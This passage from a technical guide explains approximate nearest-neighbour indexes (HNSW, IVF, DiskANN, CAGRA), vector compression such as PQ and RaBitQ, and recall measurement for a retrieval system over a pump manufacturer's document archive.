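The work per search also grows faster than many descriptions of HNSW suggest. Malkov and Yashunin argued that it grows with the logarithm of the number of vectors, but their scaling tests used random vectors of at most eight dimensions. In *A Power Law in Logarithm's Clothing*, Maghrebi, Eslami and Dayan (2026) tested HNSW and a similar graph, Vamana, on eight datasets, with recall fixed at levels between 90% and 99%. The number of comparisons grew roughly as Nᶜ, where N is the number of vectors and c is between 0 and 1, though growth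 began to slow at the largest sizes on two datasets. If c were 0.3, going from 1 million to 10 million vectors would double the work, whereas logarithmic growth would add only a sixth.

At least 80% of the comparisons took place near the question, after the search had already reached the right neighbourhood. Maghrebi and colleagues explain this by the number of vectors that are almost as close as the true neighbours. If the search has to cover a region 1 + ε times as wide as the one that holds the k nearest vectors, that region contains about

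k(1 + ε)ᵈ

vectors. Here d is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the data vary locally, which is much smaller than the length of the vectors. For a set of Wikipedia embeddings d was about 30, and for embeddings of scientific papers from an OpenAI model it was about 46. With k = 10 and an illustrative ε of 0.1, the region would hold about 170 vectors in the first case and 800 in the second. A change of embedding model can therefore make the same index slower or less accurate.

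As an archive grows, an HNSW index with fixed settings loses recall, and efSearch has to rise to make up for it. This is not a reason to prefer IVF, because IVF search time also follows a power law in the number of vectors, N. In Douze and colleagues' tests, it grew as N^0.34 when the index had to find the nearest neighbour 90% of the time, and as N^0.45 at 99%.

### Graphs on disk and on GPUs

DiskANN moves most of a graph index from memory to a solid-state drive. It keeps compressed copies of the vectors in memory and uses them to decide which point to visit next. Each visit reads the point's links and full vector from the drive, and the full vectors determine the final ranking. Each read takes tens to hundreds of microseconds, according to *NemoANN* (2026), so DiskANN requests several points at once. Its Vamana graph keeps more long links than HNSW so that a search needs fewer steps. *DiskANN*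 (Subramanya, Devvrit and colleagues, 2019) reports more than 5,000 searches a second over a billion image vectors, using 64 GB of memory and 16 cores. The average search took under 3 milliseconds, and searches found the single nearest neighbour at least 95% of the time. DiskANN stores points in 4 KB blocks. One of the pump archive's vectors fills a block, so each point would need a second block for its links, and the archive would take up 82 GB on the drive. Like HNSW, DiskANN can get stuck in a local optimum, and errors in the compressed copies may also lead it away from a neighbour. Adding a vector changes the links of many others, which requires many small writes to the drive. *FreshDiskANN* (2021) therefore collects recent changes in a separate index in memory.

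CAGRA (Ootomo, Naruse and colleagues, 2023) is a graph index for GPUs, which make thousands of comparisons at once but are inefficient when each step depends on the last. It gives every point the same number of links, so that the work divides evenly, and starts searches from random points instead of using upper layers as HNSW does. To build the graph, CAGRA first links each point to two or three times as many near neighbours as it will keep. It then removes the links that are easiest to replace with a two-step detour, and adds links in the opposite direction so that fewer points are unreachable. In tests by NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs, CAGRA answered large batches of queries 33 to 77 times as fast as HNSW at 90% to 95% recall, and built its graph 2.2 to 27 times as fast. The tests compared a GPU with ordinary processors, so they don't show which is cheaper per query. The pump archive would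 fit on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory.

### Why vector length can mislead a graph

Graph search works because a neighbour's neighbour is usually close too. For Euclidean distance the triangle inequality guarantees this to some extent: if y is within 2 of the question and z is within 3 of y, then z is within 5 of the question. Inner products of vectors with different lengths offer no such guarantee. Take

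q = (1, 0), y = (5, 5), z = (−3, 9).

The inner products of q with y (5) and y with z (30) are both high, but that of q with z is −3. A search for q that has reached y would waste a step following the link to z.

Long vectors also receive most of the links. In *Understanding and Improving Proximity Graph based Maximum Inner Product Search*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2019) ran exact inner-product searches on four datasets. The longest 5% of vectors made up 87.5% to 100% of the top-ten results, even though most vectors in two of the datasets had similar lengths. In graphs built with the inner product, these longest vectors had 3 to 20 times as many incoming links as the average.

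This bias toward long vectors is partly useful because the best matches are usually among them, and such graphs were faster than earlier methods. But the search also spends time on long vectors that point in the wrong direction, and it may miss a short vector that is a true match because few links lead to it. Liu and colleagues improved the results by first searching a second graph built only on the angles between vectors.

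Most modern embedding models avoid the problem by producing vectors of length 1, according to *RSLM* (2026), a paper on vector compression. For other models, an engineer can add the extra coordinate described earlier, as *Fast and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search for High-Dimensional LLM Embeddings* (2026) does to make ordinary graphs usable. Dividing every vector by its length is simpler but can change the ranking, so an engineer needs to check gold recall under exact search first.

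Unequal vector lengths also make IVF lists uneven, because long centroids attract too many vectors. Faiss offers a version of k-means that resets every centroid to length 1 after each round.

### What recent benchmarks show

*VIBE* (Jääsaari, Hyvönen and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 indexes on modern embeddings. One of its datasets is nearly the same size as the pump archive, with 8.8 million web passages, each represented by 1,024 numbers. At 95% search recall, graph indexes were the fastest on ordinary processors but took longer to build. CAGRA was the fastest on GPUs. The best indexes of both kinds used compressed vectors.

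For most datasets, the test queries were vectors held back from the collection. Questions to a RAG system differ more from the stored passages, since they are much shorter and some embedding models add an instruction only to the question. General-purpose indexes performed significantly worse on datasets with such a mismatch. The pump manufacturer should therefore test an index with real questions instead of relying on published speeds.

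Graph indexes can be much faster than uncompressed IVF when a search has to find nearly every neighbour. *NeuRoute* (2026) reports that on 100 million image vectors, IVF answered 309 queries a second at 99.1% recall, while HNSW answered 28,084 at nearly perfect recall. IVF has to read many more lists to find the last few neighbours because they may lie in distant cells. *Towards Robustness* (2025) found that the two kinds of index also distribute their misses differently across queries, so equal average recall doesn't mean equal results for every question.

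Other sources favour IVF for heavy loads. According to the Faiss guidelines, an IVF index with compressed vectors is faster than HNSW if a second step recomputes the exact distances of the best candidates. *RSLM* states that graphs answer a single query faster, but that IVF has higher throughput when many queries arrive together. These claims are consistent with the *NeuRoute* figures, which are for uncompressed IVF. They suggest that compression affects speed as much as the choice between IVF and a graph.

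IVF also handles changes better than HNSW. To add a chunk, IVF only has to find the nearest centroid and append the vector to a list, whereas HNSW has to search the graph and rewire the new point's neighbours. In *HAKES*, partitioned indexes gained a clear advantage as the share of writes rose. Deleting from an HNSW index is even harder than adding to it, and Faiss doesn't allow it because it would destroy the graph's structure. Other software does, but Douze and colleagues consider its repairs to the graph suboptimal. A program can instead hide deleted chunks from the results and rebuild the index from time to time.

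### Choosing an index

Douze and colleagues recommend graph indexes when memory is not a constraint, which typically means below 1 million vectors. Above 10 million, building time usually becomes the limiting factor, and they consider IVF the only option within Faiss once the vectors have to be compressed to fit in memory. Together with the later benchmarks, this suggests the following starting points:

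| Situation | Index |
|---|---|
| Up to about 100,000 chunks, only a few thousand searches, or a very narrow filter | Flat |
| Up to about 10 million chunks, enough memory, few deletions | HNSW |
| Frequent additions and deletions, or compressed vectors | IVF |
| Full vectors too large for memory, but a fast solid-state drive | DiskANN |
| Thousands of queries a second, and vectors that fit in GPU memory | CAGRA |

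The pump archive is at the upper end of the range for HNSW. Its vectors and links take about 44 GB, which fits on a server with 64 GB of memory. HNSW with M = 32 is therefore a good first choice if the documents rarely change. If service notes arrive and expire all day, IVF with 65,536 lists would be easier to maintain.

The number of searches could change this decision. If technicians ask 500 questions a day, a flat index takes 200 seconds in total to answer them, never misses a neighbour and requires no tuning. But a search agent like those in the BrowseComp-Plus tests might search 20 times per question, and the flat index would then add 8 seconds to each answer.

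## Compressing the stored vectors

An HNSW index of the pump archive takes about 44 GB, of which the vectors take 41 GB. Quantization replaces each vector with a short code that approximates it. This saves memory and reading time, but every distance becomes an estimate, so even a search that compares the question with all 10 million codes can return the wrong ten chunks.

### Scalar quantization

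Scalar quantization shortens each number separately. The 8-bit version finds the smallest and largest value in each dimension, divides the range between them into 255 equal steps, and stores the position of the nearest step. If a dimension runs from −0.100 to 0.155, each step is 0.001, so 0.0374 is stored as 137 and decodes to 0.037. Each number then takes one byte instead of four, so the pump archive shrinks from 41 GB to 10 GB. With 4 bits, each dimension has 16 levels and the archive takes 5 GB.

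Some rounding errors raise a score and others lower it, so they partly cancel. According to *RSLM*, this lets longer vectors tolerate coarser rounding. In its test on Wikipedia embeddings of 3,072 numbers each, the 30 candidates retrieved included 99% of the 20 nearest neighbours with 3 bits per number, and 94% with 2 bits.

The range of values a code covers can matter as much as its number of bits. In *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers*, Tremblay Thibault, Killijian and colleagues (2026) needed very short codes because they searched encrypted vectors, where extra bits add a lot of overhead. They used one range for all dimensions. In the embedding model BGE-large, a single dimension holds over 5% of every vector's squared length, and a range wide enough for that dimension makes the steps about four times too coarse for the others. At 3 bits,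 this lowered nDCG@10 on a set of scientific claims to 77% of its full-precision value. Clipping the largest 1% of values raised that to 97%. Douze and colleagues describe another remedy, which is to apply a random rotation that spreads large values over all dimensions without changing any distances.

### Product quantization

Scalar quantization needs at least one bit per number. Product quantization (PQ) can use less because it encodes several numbers together:

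1. Split every vector into M parts of equal length.
2. For each part, run k-means on a sample of the archive to learn a codebook, usually of 256 codewords.
3. Replace each part of each vector with the number of its nearest codeword. With 256 codewords, this number fits in one byte.
4. When a question arrives, split its vector in the same way but leave it uncompressed. Compute the squared distance from each part to every codeword in that part's codebook, and put the results in a lookup table.
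5. For each chunk, look up the M table entries that match its code and add them. The sum is the estimated squared distance.

With M = 64, each part of a pump vector has 16 numbers and each code takes 64 bytes. The archive shrinks to

10,000,000 × 64 bytes = 0.64 GB,

and the codebooks add only about 1 MB. Filling the table takes as much work as comparing the question with 256 full vectors. After that, each chunk needs 64 look-ups instead of 1,024 multiplications.

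A small example shows how the estimate can go wrong. Take vectors of four numbers, split into two parts, where both codebooks contain the codewords 0 = (0, 0) and 1 = (4, 4). The question is (3, 3, 1, 1), which gives this lookup table:

| Codeword | Squared distance from part 1, (3, 3) | Squared distance from part 2, (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 = (0, 0) | 18 | 2 |
| 1 = (4, 4) | 2 | 18 |

Two chunks are at nearly the same distance from the question:

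| Chunk | Vector | Code | True squared distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 2, 1, 1) | 0, 0 | 5 | 18 + 2 = 20 |
| Y | (5, 4, 0, 1) | 1, 0 | 6 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

X is nearer to the question, but its estimated distance is much larger than Y's. The first part of X, (1, 2), is closer to (0, 0) than to (4, 4), so the code replaces it with (0, 0), which is farther from the question. Y's code makes Y appear closer than it is. With 256 codewords per part, the errors are much smaller, but two chunks can still be ranked in the wrong order if their true distances differ by less than the error.

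### IVF and PQ together

Even with short codes, an exhaustive search of the pump archive would need 640 million look-ups per question. Engineers therefore often combine PQ with an inverted file (IVFPQ). They use the inverted file to select which lists to read, and PQ to estimate the distances from the query to the vectors in those lists.

IVFPQ usually encodes the residual, which is the difference between a chunk's vector x and the centroid c of its list. Residuals vary less than whole vectors, so the same number of codewords covers them more finely. Writing r for the residual, the inner product with the question is

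q·x = q·c + q·r.

The search has already computed q·c when choosing the lists, and one lookup table gives the estimate of q·r for every list. With 65,536 lists and nprobe = 256, the search reads about 39,000 codes, which take 2.5 MB, compared with 160 MB for the full vectors. The codes, identifiers and centroids together take about 1 GB.

An IVFPQ search can miss a neighbour because it doesn't read the list containing it or because the neighbour's compressed code ranks it too low. Raising nprobe helps only with unread lists. VecDBLens's retention figure for IVFPQ combines both kinds of loss. An engineer can separate them by running the test questions once with every list read, since any loss that remains comes from compression.

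### Scoring a longer list again

A true neighbour that the codes rank too low is often still among the first hundred. The search can therefore fetch more than k candidates, use the full vectors to compute their exact distances to the query, and keep the k closest.

Suppose k = 10, and the ten best estimates include seven of the ten true neighbours, so search recall is 0.7. The codes rank the other three 14th, 31st and 240th. If the search fetches 100 candidates and scores them again with exact distances, the nine true neighbours among them take the first nine places and recall rises to 0.9. The neighbour ranked 240th is found only if the list has at least 240 candidates. Douze and colleagues therefore recommend judging the compressed search by the fraction of true neighbours that appear anywhere in the candidate list.

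Re-scoring reads only 0.4 MB per question here, but the full 41 GB has to remain available. Keeping it in memory would cancel the saving, so many systems put it on a solid-state drive. Re-scoring can't do better than exact search with the same embeddings, whereas a reranker reads the text and may do better.

*HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026) tested 33 embedding models on 551 small retrieval tasks. Rounding each number to 8 bits lowered nDCG@10 by an average of 1.95 points out of 100, and keeping only its sign lowered it by 6.50. Re-scoring the top 100 results reduced these losses to 0.09 and 0.93 points.

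With one-bit codes, some models' scores fell much more than the average. A small multilingual E5 model's score fell from 53.6 to 17.8, and re-scoring raised it only to 38.8 because some relevant documents were not among the 100 candidates. A Jina model's score fell from 64.9 to 62.9, and re-scoring recovered almost all of the loss. Neither model size nor vector length explained the differences, so Tateno attributes them to training. The collections had at most about 10,000 documents, so 100 candidates were at least about 1% of each. In the pump archive, 100 candidates would be one chunk in every 100,000, so re-scoring might recover less.

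### One-bit codes with an error bound

Gao and Long developed a more reliable one-bit code in *RaBitQ* (2024). It encodes a vector in four steps:

1. Subtract a centroid, such as that of the vector's IVF list, and scale the difference to length 1. Call the result o.
2. Apply a random rotation, the same one for every vector, so that no dimension dominates.
3. Store the sign of each rotated number. For vectors of D numbers, the signs represent a vector ō whose entries are all +1/√D or −1/√D.
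4. Store two more values, the original distance from the centroid and the inner product ō·o, which is usually about 0.8.

The question goes through the same centring, scaling and rotation. If q is now the result, the search estimates o·q as

(ō·q) / (ō·o).

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over the random rotations. Gao, Gou and colleagues (2025), in *Practical and Asymptotically Optimal Quantization of High-Dimensional Vectors in Euclidean Space*, restate the bound on its error as

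√(1 − (ō·o)²) / (ō·o) × ε₀ / √(D − 1),

where a larger ε₀ makes the bound wider but less likely to fail. For D = 1,024 and ō·o = 0.8, this is about 0.023 × ε₀. *RaanA* (2025) gives an empirical limit of 5.75 / (2ᵇ√D) for codes with b bits per number. That is 0.09 for one bit and 0.011 for four. These errors apply to the scaled differences from the centroid. If the question and the chunk are each 0.6 from it, an error of 0.09 changes their inner product by 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.09, or about 0.03.

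The bound lets a search choose which candidates to rescore, instead of always rescoring 100. *RaBitQ-SSD* (2026) explains how the bound gives a lower limit on each chunk's distance. Suppose the tenth-best squared distance so far is 0.50 and the estimates are accurate to within 0.065. A chunk with an estimate of 0.60 can't be nearer than 0.535, so the search drops it without reading its full vector. A chunk with an estimate of 0.54 could be as near as 0.475, so the search checks it. PQ has no such bound, and Gao and Long report that it fails disastrously on some real datasets.

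A one-bit RaBitQ code for a pump vector takes 136 bytes, so the archive's codes take 1.36 GB, about twice as much as the PQ codes above. Neither method usually gives good recall at such high compression without re-scoring. Gao, Gou and colleagues extended RaBitQ to several bits per number and, without re-scoring, reached over 95% search recall at about 6.4-fold compression and over 99% at about 4.5-fold. At those ratios, the pump archive's codes would take 6.4 GB and 9.1 GB.

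Gao, Gou and colleagues report that the original RaBitQ estimates distances more accurately than PQ, and in less time, when the codes are the same length. In their own tests, the extended version also had higher recall than every other method they compared, on all datasets and at the same number of bits.

### Shortened embeddings

Engineers can shorten the vectors from some embedding models by dropping the numbers at the end. Matryoshka training makes this possible by applying the training loss to shortened versions of each vector, such as the first 64, 128 or 256 numbers, as well as to the whole vector. The model then learns to put the most useful information first. Vectors from models without this training do poorly when truncated.

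Tateno found that keeping half of each vector's numbers preserved about 99% of the retrieval score, and keeping a quarter preserved about 95%. In *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization*, Ponel, Polignano and colleagues (2026) combined truncation with 8-bit rounding on a model with 1,024 numbers per vector. Retrieval kept 92% of its score at 256 numbers and 66% at 64, and nearly all of the loss came from truncation. The averages over all task types, including classification and clustering, were 96% and 86%, so a general benchmark score can hide much of the loss in retrieval. Their three retrieval collections were small, and they expect larger losses on bigger ones.

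Truncated vectors can also be used for a fast first search before re-scoring. A vector cut to 256 numbers of one bit each takes 32 bytes. Tateno found that starting from these vectors and re-scoring with the full ones preserved 88% to 98% of the original score across 11 Matryoshka models, again on small collections.

### When compression loses the gold passage

Most compression errors swap passages with nearly equal scores, and many of these swaps are harmless. Tremblay Thibault and colleagues searched 2.68 million Wikipedia passages exhaustively, so only rounding could change the results. With BGE-large at 3 bits, the top five passages matched the full-precision top five in 82% of positions, but still included a relevant passage for 70% of 300 questions, the same share as at full precision. At 2 bits, the share fell to 60%.

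The loss of gold recall also depends on the embedding model and the size of the collection. The following figures are gold recall at k = 5 as a percentage of its full-precision value:

| Model | 2.68 million passages, 4 bits | 2.68 million, 3 bits | 2.68 million, 2 bits | 10,000 passages, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-embed | 99.8 | 99.0 | 89.9 | 99.2 |
| BGE-large | 99.7 | 98.5 | 86.1 | 97.7 |
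| E5-large | 97.3 | 92.0 | 77.1 | 96.5 |

A test on 10,000 passages would make 2-bit codes look nearly free. (The team also rounded the question's vector, which most indexes leave alone, so the losses in an ordinary index may be smaller.)

These differences depend largely on the size of the gaps between scores relative to the rounding error. If a stored vector's numbers are rounded to steps of size s, each number's error has a standard deviation of s/√12. The error in the vector's inner product with a question vector of length 1 has the same standard deviation. Rounding the question vector adds a similar error. On the scientific claims at 4 bits, the median gap between the two best scores was 7.0 times the combined error for BGE-large and 3.5 times for E5-large. Across six models and two collections, this ratio almost perfectly predicted how often the top result stayed the same after rounding.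 Arctic-embed, whose training took quantization into account, had the largest ratio.

A single gold passage is most likely to drop out of the top k when it ranks close to k. Suppose the estimated cosines can be off by 0.02. A gold passage with a cosine of 0.82 stays in the top ten if the passage in 11th place has 0.74. If the gold passage is ninth with 0.751 and the 11th has 0.749, many lower passages could overtake it. At k = 1, the gold passage is lost if even one passage overtakes it, and Tremblay Thibault and colleagues saw the largest drops in accuracy there.

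Chunks of the same document often have nearly equal scores, so compression can replace the P-40 warranty paragraph in the search results with another paragraph from the same manual. A test that scores whole documents would not detect this change. For BGE-large at 3 bits, the top result came from the same document as before compression for 87% of the scientific claims, but was the same chunk for only 82%.

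Averages can also hide losses, because compression moves some gold passages into the top k while pushing others out. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) measured this after compressing an embedding model instead of the stored vectors. In a search for images by caption, one in nine correct top results became wrong, but almost as many wrong results became right, so the share of correct top results fell by only 1.3%.

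### Choosing a code for the archive

The pump archive could use any of these codes:

| Stored form | Bytes per vector | Size of the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 4,096 | 41 GB |
| 8 bits per number | 1,024 | 10.2 GB |
| 4 bits per number | 512 | 5.1 GB |
| First 256 numbers, 8 bits each | 256 | 2.6 GB |
| RaBitQ, one bit per number | 136 | 1.4 GB |
| PQ, 64 one-byte codes | 64 | 0.6 GB |

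With 8-bit vectors, an HNSW index would take about 13 GB, which fits on a 16 GB server if little else runs there. 8-bit vectors are a sensible first choice because they carry only a small risk of missing gold passages. One-bit and PQ codes make sense when memory is scarcer, as long as the full vectors are on a fast drive for re-scoring.

Before building the final index, an engineer can search the compressed vectors exhaustively with the 300 test questions and count how many questions lose their gold passage and how many gain it. If several lose it, the engineer can try a longer candidate list first, then more bits per number.

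## Setting search effort and checking recall

An engineer can trade speed for recall without rebuilding an index by changing its search effort (nprobe for IVF, efSearch for HNSW). The right value depends on the vectors and the questions, so the only way to find it is to compare the index's results with those of exact search.

### Measuring recall at several settings

For the pump archive, the procedure has five steps:

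1. Take about 2,000 real questions from the search log. Search recall needs no human labels, so this sample can be much larger than the set of 300 test questions.
2. Run exact search on the full-precision vectors and save the identifiers and distances of each question's nearest chunks. At 0.4 seconds per question, this takes about 13 minutes.
3. Run the same questions through the index with efSearch at 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 1,280. Record the recall of every question, and the number of questions per second under a realistic load.
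4. Plot mean recall against speed, and look at how recall is distributed over the questions at each setting.
5. Choose the lowest effort that meets the requirement, and confirm it on questions that played no part in the choice.

k has to be the largest number of results the system will ever request, which may be 100 if a reranker follows. Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases*, found that recall falls as k grows if search effort stays the same.

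Vectors held back from the collection are a poor substitute for real queries for tuning an index. Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, tuned several indexes on such vectors to a mean recall of 0.99 and then sent them real user questions or image captions. At k = 100, between 51% and 99.6% of these queries had a recall below 0.99. In the worst case, an IVF index that searched for images by caption, mean recall at k = 10 was 0.37. Tuning on 1,000 real queries instead reduced the share below 0.99 to between 4.5% and 18.7%, although some indexes could not reach the target mean at any setting.

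Finding the last few true neighbours takes the most search effort. *Towards Robustness* reports tests of an IVF index with 10,000 lists over 10 million image vectors. Reading eight lists instead of one raised the share of queries that returned at least three of their ten true neighbours from 46% to 91%, and at 64 lists that share was already above 99.7%. Going from 64 to 1,024 lists raised the share that returned at least nine of the ten from 84% to 99.85%, but reduced throughput from 3,395 queries a second to 218.

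### What the mean recall hides

Mean recall can hide questions for which an index finds none of the true nearest neighbours. Suppose two indexes are each tested on ten questions with k = 10. One finds nine of the ten true neighbours for every question. The other finds all ten for nine of the questions and none for the last. Both have a mean recall of 0.9.

*Towards Robustness* proposes a measure that separates them. For m queries with recalls R₁ to Rₘ,

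Robustness-δ@K = (number of queries with Rᵢ ≥ δ) / m,

where K is the number of neighbours requested. In the example, Robustness-0.1@10 is 1.0 for the first index and 0.9 for the second. At a threshold of δ = 1 the order reverses, with 0 for the first and 0.9 for the second, so the choice of δ matters. A question that needs a single passage may survive a low recall, while a question that needs four passages calls for a higher threshold.

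The paper compared real indexes on the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO, each at a mean recall of 0.9 with k = 10. DiskANN, in a version that runs in memory, found all ten neighbours for 76.6% of queries and none for 4.8%, giving it a Robustness-0.1@10 of 0.952. ScaNN, a partitioned index with compressed vectors, scored 0.991, so it found no true neighbours for only 0.9% of queries. Ranking measures such as nDCG, computed against the exact neighbours, would not have revealed this difference, because they tracked mean recall almost exactly on all four of the paper's datasets.

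The difference comes from how the two kinds of index fail. A graph search can get stuck in a local optimum, as at point D in the earlier example, and then everything it returns comes from the wrong neighbourhood. An IVF search reads the cells around the question, which usually contain at least some of the true neighbours. On the image vectors, *Towards Robustness* examined queries with a recall of 0.3 or less and found that 41% of the vectors HNSW returned for them were not among the 100 true nearest, compared with less than 2% for IVF. Puck, which partitions the vectors but refines the search with a graph, found no true neighbour for 3.4% of the MS MARCO queries, which fits this explanation.

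Graph indexes did better on the share of queries with high recall. On the image vectors, again at a mean recall of 0.9, DiskANN found at least nine of the ten neighbours for 81% of queries and ScaNN for 77%. HNSW on MS MARCO also had fewer extreme failures than DiskANN, so graph indexes do not always have many of them.

Higher search effort helps a graph search escape local optima but slows it down. With efSearch at 4,096 and M at 128, HNSW found at least three neighbours for 99.88% of the image queries but processed only 451 queries a second. The IVF index reached 99.75% at 3,395 queries a second. Raising M from 16 to 32 also helped, but values beyond 32 added little.

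Finding rare failures takes a large sample. If the search returns no true neighbour for 0.5% of questions, a sample of 300 will contain one or two such cases and a sample of 2,000 will contain about ten. Reading those ten usually shows whether they have something in common.

### When one group of queries does much worse

Low recall can be concentrated in one kind of query. Mahdizadeh Shahri, Prammer and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Reducing Search Quality Differences in Vector Similarity Search*, built an HNSW index in pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to the PostgreSQL database. They used k-means to divide the vector space into groups and assigned each query to the group with the nearest centroid. Mean recall was 0.87, but it was 0.21 in one group and 0.99 in another of similar size. More than 90% of the words in the low-recall group were Arabic, and more than 92% of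 those in the high-recall group were in Latin script.

These were GloVe vectors, which represent single words from Twitter posts, and the queries were other words from the same set, so an index over modern passage embeddings might not treat Arabic questions this way. Still, the result shows that an acceptable mean recall can hide very poor results for a whole class of users. The pump manufacturer should therefore calculate recall separately for each language and document type.

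Raising efSearch for everyone is a wasteful remedy. An increase from 20 to 160 raised recall from 0.32 to 0.70 in a low group, but also spent more time on a high group that was already at 0.90. Mahdizadeh Shahri and colleagues therefore built RCheck, which sets the effort for each group separately and repeats the following cycle every 15 seconds:

1. Assign each incoming query to a group and search with that group's current effort.
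2. Run exact search in the background on 2% of the queries and estimate each group's recall.
3. From earlier measurements, estimate how much a change in effort would change each group's recall and speed.
4. Starting with the groups farthest from the target, raise the effort where recall is too low and lower it where recall is higher than necessary, within the operator's limits on throughput and latency.

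On the word vectors, at a target recall of 0.85, RCheck processed 41% more queries per second than the best single setting. At equal throughput, it raised the share of queries that reached 0.85 from 38.7% to 46.7% in one comparison and from 55% to 62.6% in another. Most of the unevenness in recall is evidently within groups, where a shared setting can't remove it. Using 200 smaller groups didn't help, because each had too few sampled queries for a reliable estimate.

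The exact searches would take a lot of computation on a larger archive. The largest collection in these tests had about a million short vectors. In the pump archive, checking 2% of questions at 0.4 seconds each adds an average of 8 milliseconds per question, several times the 2 milliseconds of the IVF search described earlier. Checking one question in a thousand adds only 0.4 milliseconds, but each cycle would have to be much longer to collect enough samples. If the groups are known in advance, such as German and English questions, it is much simpler to measure each group once and give it a fixed search effort.

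### Guaranteeing the recall of every query

Tuning on a sample can't promise anything about the next question. Loh and Lee's method, PQR-Search, does. The operator chooses a target recall τ and a failure probability p, and for every query the method ensures that

Pr[recall < τ] ≤ p.

The probability comes from a random rotation inside the index, as in RaBitQ, and not from an assumption that future queries will resemble past ones. A search works as follows:

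1. Compute exact distances for the chunks in the lists nearest to the question. The k-th smallest of them becomes the search radius, since no true neighbour can be farther away than that.
2. Check the one-bit codes of all other chunks, including those in lists an ordinary IVF search would skip. Discard a chunk if the error bound puts it outside the radius.
3. Compute exact distances for the chunks that remain, and shrink the radius whenever a closer one turns up.

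The method misses a true neighbour only if the error bound fails for that chunk, and the theory behind the rotation gives a limit on how often this can happen. Graph search has no such guarantee because it provides no information about the vectors it doesn't visit.

Recall fell below the target in 45 of 4,176,000 trials on unchanging collections. When queries arrived one at a time, PQR-Search was about 23 times as fast as exhaustive search with Faiss. The same speed-up would cut the pump archive's search time from 0.4 seconds to about 17 milliseconds. PQR-Search took 2.5 times as long per query as HNSW tuned to a mean recall of 0.99, but with HNSW between 3.3% and 29.2% of queries had recall below 0.99.

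At k = 100, a query can fall just below 0.99 recall by missing only two neighbours. Loh and Lee write that RAG can usually tolerate a few misses, and they offer a mode that takes less computation but guarantees only the expected recall of each query. The stricter guarantee suits tasks such as legal review, where a single missed document is an error, but it covers only the exact nearest neighbours. A query that fails may also keep failing until the index draws a new rotation.

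### Three measures that tolerate harmless misses

Because plain search recall counts harmless misses too, researchers have proposed three alternatives.

*Semantic Recall for Vector Search* (Kuffo, Tsakalidou and colleagues, 2026) introduces **semantic recall**, the share of the relevant items among the k exact neighbours that the approximate search returns. A person or a language model judges which of those neighbours are relevant to the question.

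**Tolerant recall**, from the same paper, needs no judge. A returned passage may stand in for a missed neighbour if its score is at most x% lower than the neighbour's, but each passage may stand in for only one neighbour. Tolerant recall is the largest share of the k neighbours that can be matched this way.

**Inverse distance ratio**, which Dimitropoulos favours, compares distances position by position. If dᵢ is the distance to the i-th true neighbour and d̃ᵢ the distance to the i-th passage returned, the measure is

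k / Σ(d̃ᵢ / dᵢ).

It is 1 if the returned passages are exactly as close as the true neighbours.

Suppose the technician asks about the P-40 warranty and the search uses k = 5. The true nearest neighbours are passages A to E, and two index settings return different passages. The distances are calculated from the cosines with the formula for vectors of length 1.

| Passage | Cosine | Distance | Relevant | Search 1 | Search 2 |
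|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: current P-40 terms | 0.820 | 0.600 | yes | found | missed |
| B: old P-40 datasheet | 0.800 | 0.632 | yes | found | found |
| C: P-44 terms | 0.755 | 0.700 | no | found | found |
| D: P-50 terms | 0.750 | 0.707 | no | missed | found |
| E: P-60 terms | 0.745 | 0.714 | no | missed | found |
| F: P-70 terms | 0.744 | 0.716 | no | returned | returned |
| G: delivery terms | 0.730 | 0.735 | no | returned | not returned |

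Search 1 finds three of the five neighbours, so its plain recall is 0.6. It finds both relevant passages, so its semantic recall is 1. With a tolerance of 1%, F can replace D because its cosine of 0.744 is above 0.99 × 0.750 = 0.7425. G can't replace E because its cosine is below the required 0.7376, so tolerant recall is 0.8. The distance ratios are 1, 1, 1, 1.012 and 1.029, so the inverse distance ratio is 5/5.041 = 0.992.

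Search 2 misses only A, and no other passage has a cosine within 1% of A's. Because A is missing, each returned passage moves up one position, which gives ratios of 1.054, 1.107, 1.010, 1.010 and 1.002.

| Measure | Search 1 | Search 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recall | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Semantic recall | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Tolerant recall | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Inverse distance ratio | 0.992 | 0.965 |

Search 2 misses the only passage that supports the correct answer, even though it has the higher plain recall. Semantic recall shows this loss most clearly, but its score of 0.5 is still too high because the relevant passage that remains gives an outdated period of 24 months. A judge who sees only the text can't tell that the period is outdated.

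Kuffo and colleagues compared the measures on MS MARCO with a compressed ScaNN index and k = 100. They had Gemini 2.5 judge the 100 exact neighbours of each of 250 questions. For the 102 questions with fewer than 20 relevant neighbours (excluding three that had none), plain recall was 0.762, tolerant recall 0.859 and semantic recall 0.903. These questions' irrelevant neighbours had nearly identical scores, about 0.001 apart, so small errors easily changed which of them were in the top 100. For questions with 80 or more relevant neighbours, plain and semantic recall were almost equal, at 0.976 and 0.978. The pattern was similar on Thai documents with a Faiss IVF index.

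Plain recall overstated the loss, but a semantic recall of 0.903 still means that the search missed about a tenth of the relevant passages. The practical gain was moderate. Tuning ScaNN for semantic recall instead of plain recall gave the same semantic recall with 14% less search effort, and tuning for tolerant recall saved 5%.

The main objection to semantic recall is the judging. It requires the original text, and the engineer has to repeat it when the documents change. The result also depends on how strictly the judge defines relevance. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with Gemini on 91% of passages, with a kappa of 0.82, but was stricter about vague answers. Unlike gold recall, semantic recall leaves out relevant passages that exact search misses, so it doesn't count the embedding model's mistakes against the index.

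Tolerant recall takes little compute and is easy to monitor, but someone has to choose the tolerance. Kuffo and colleagues used 1% for MS MARCO and 2% for the Thai documents. Tolerant recall also treats a gold passage and an irrelevant one as interchangeable if their scores are nearly the same.

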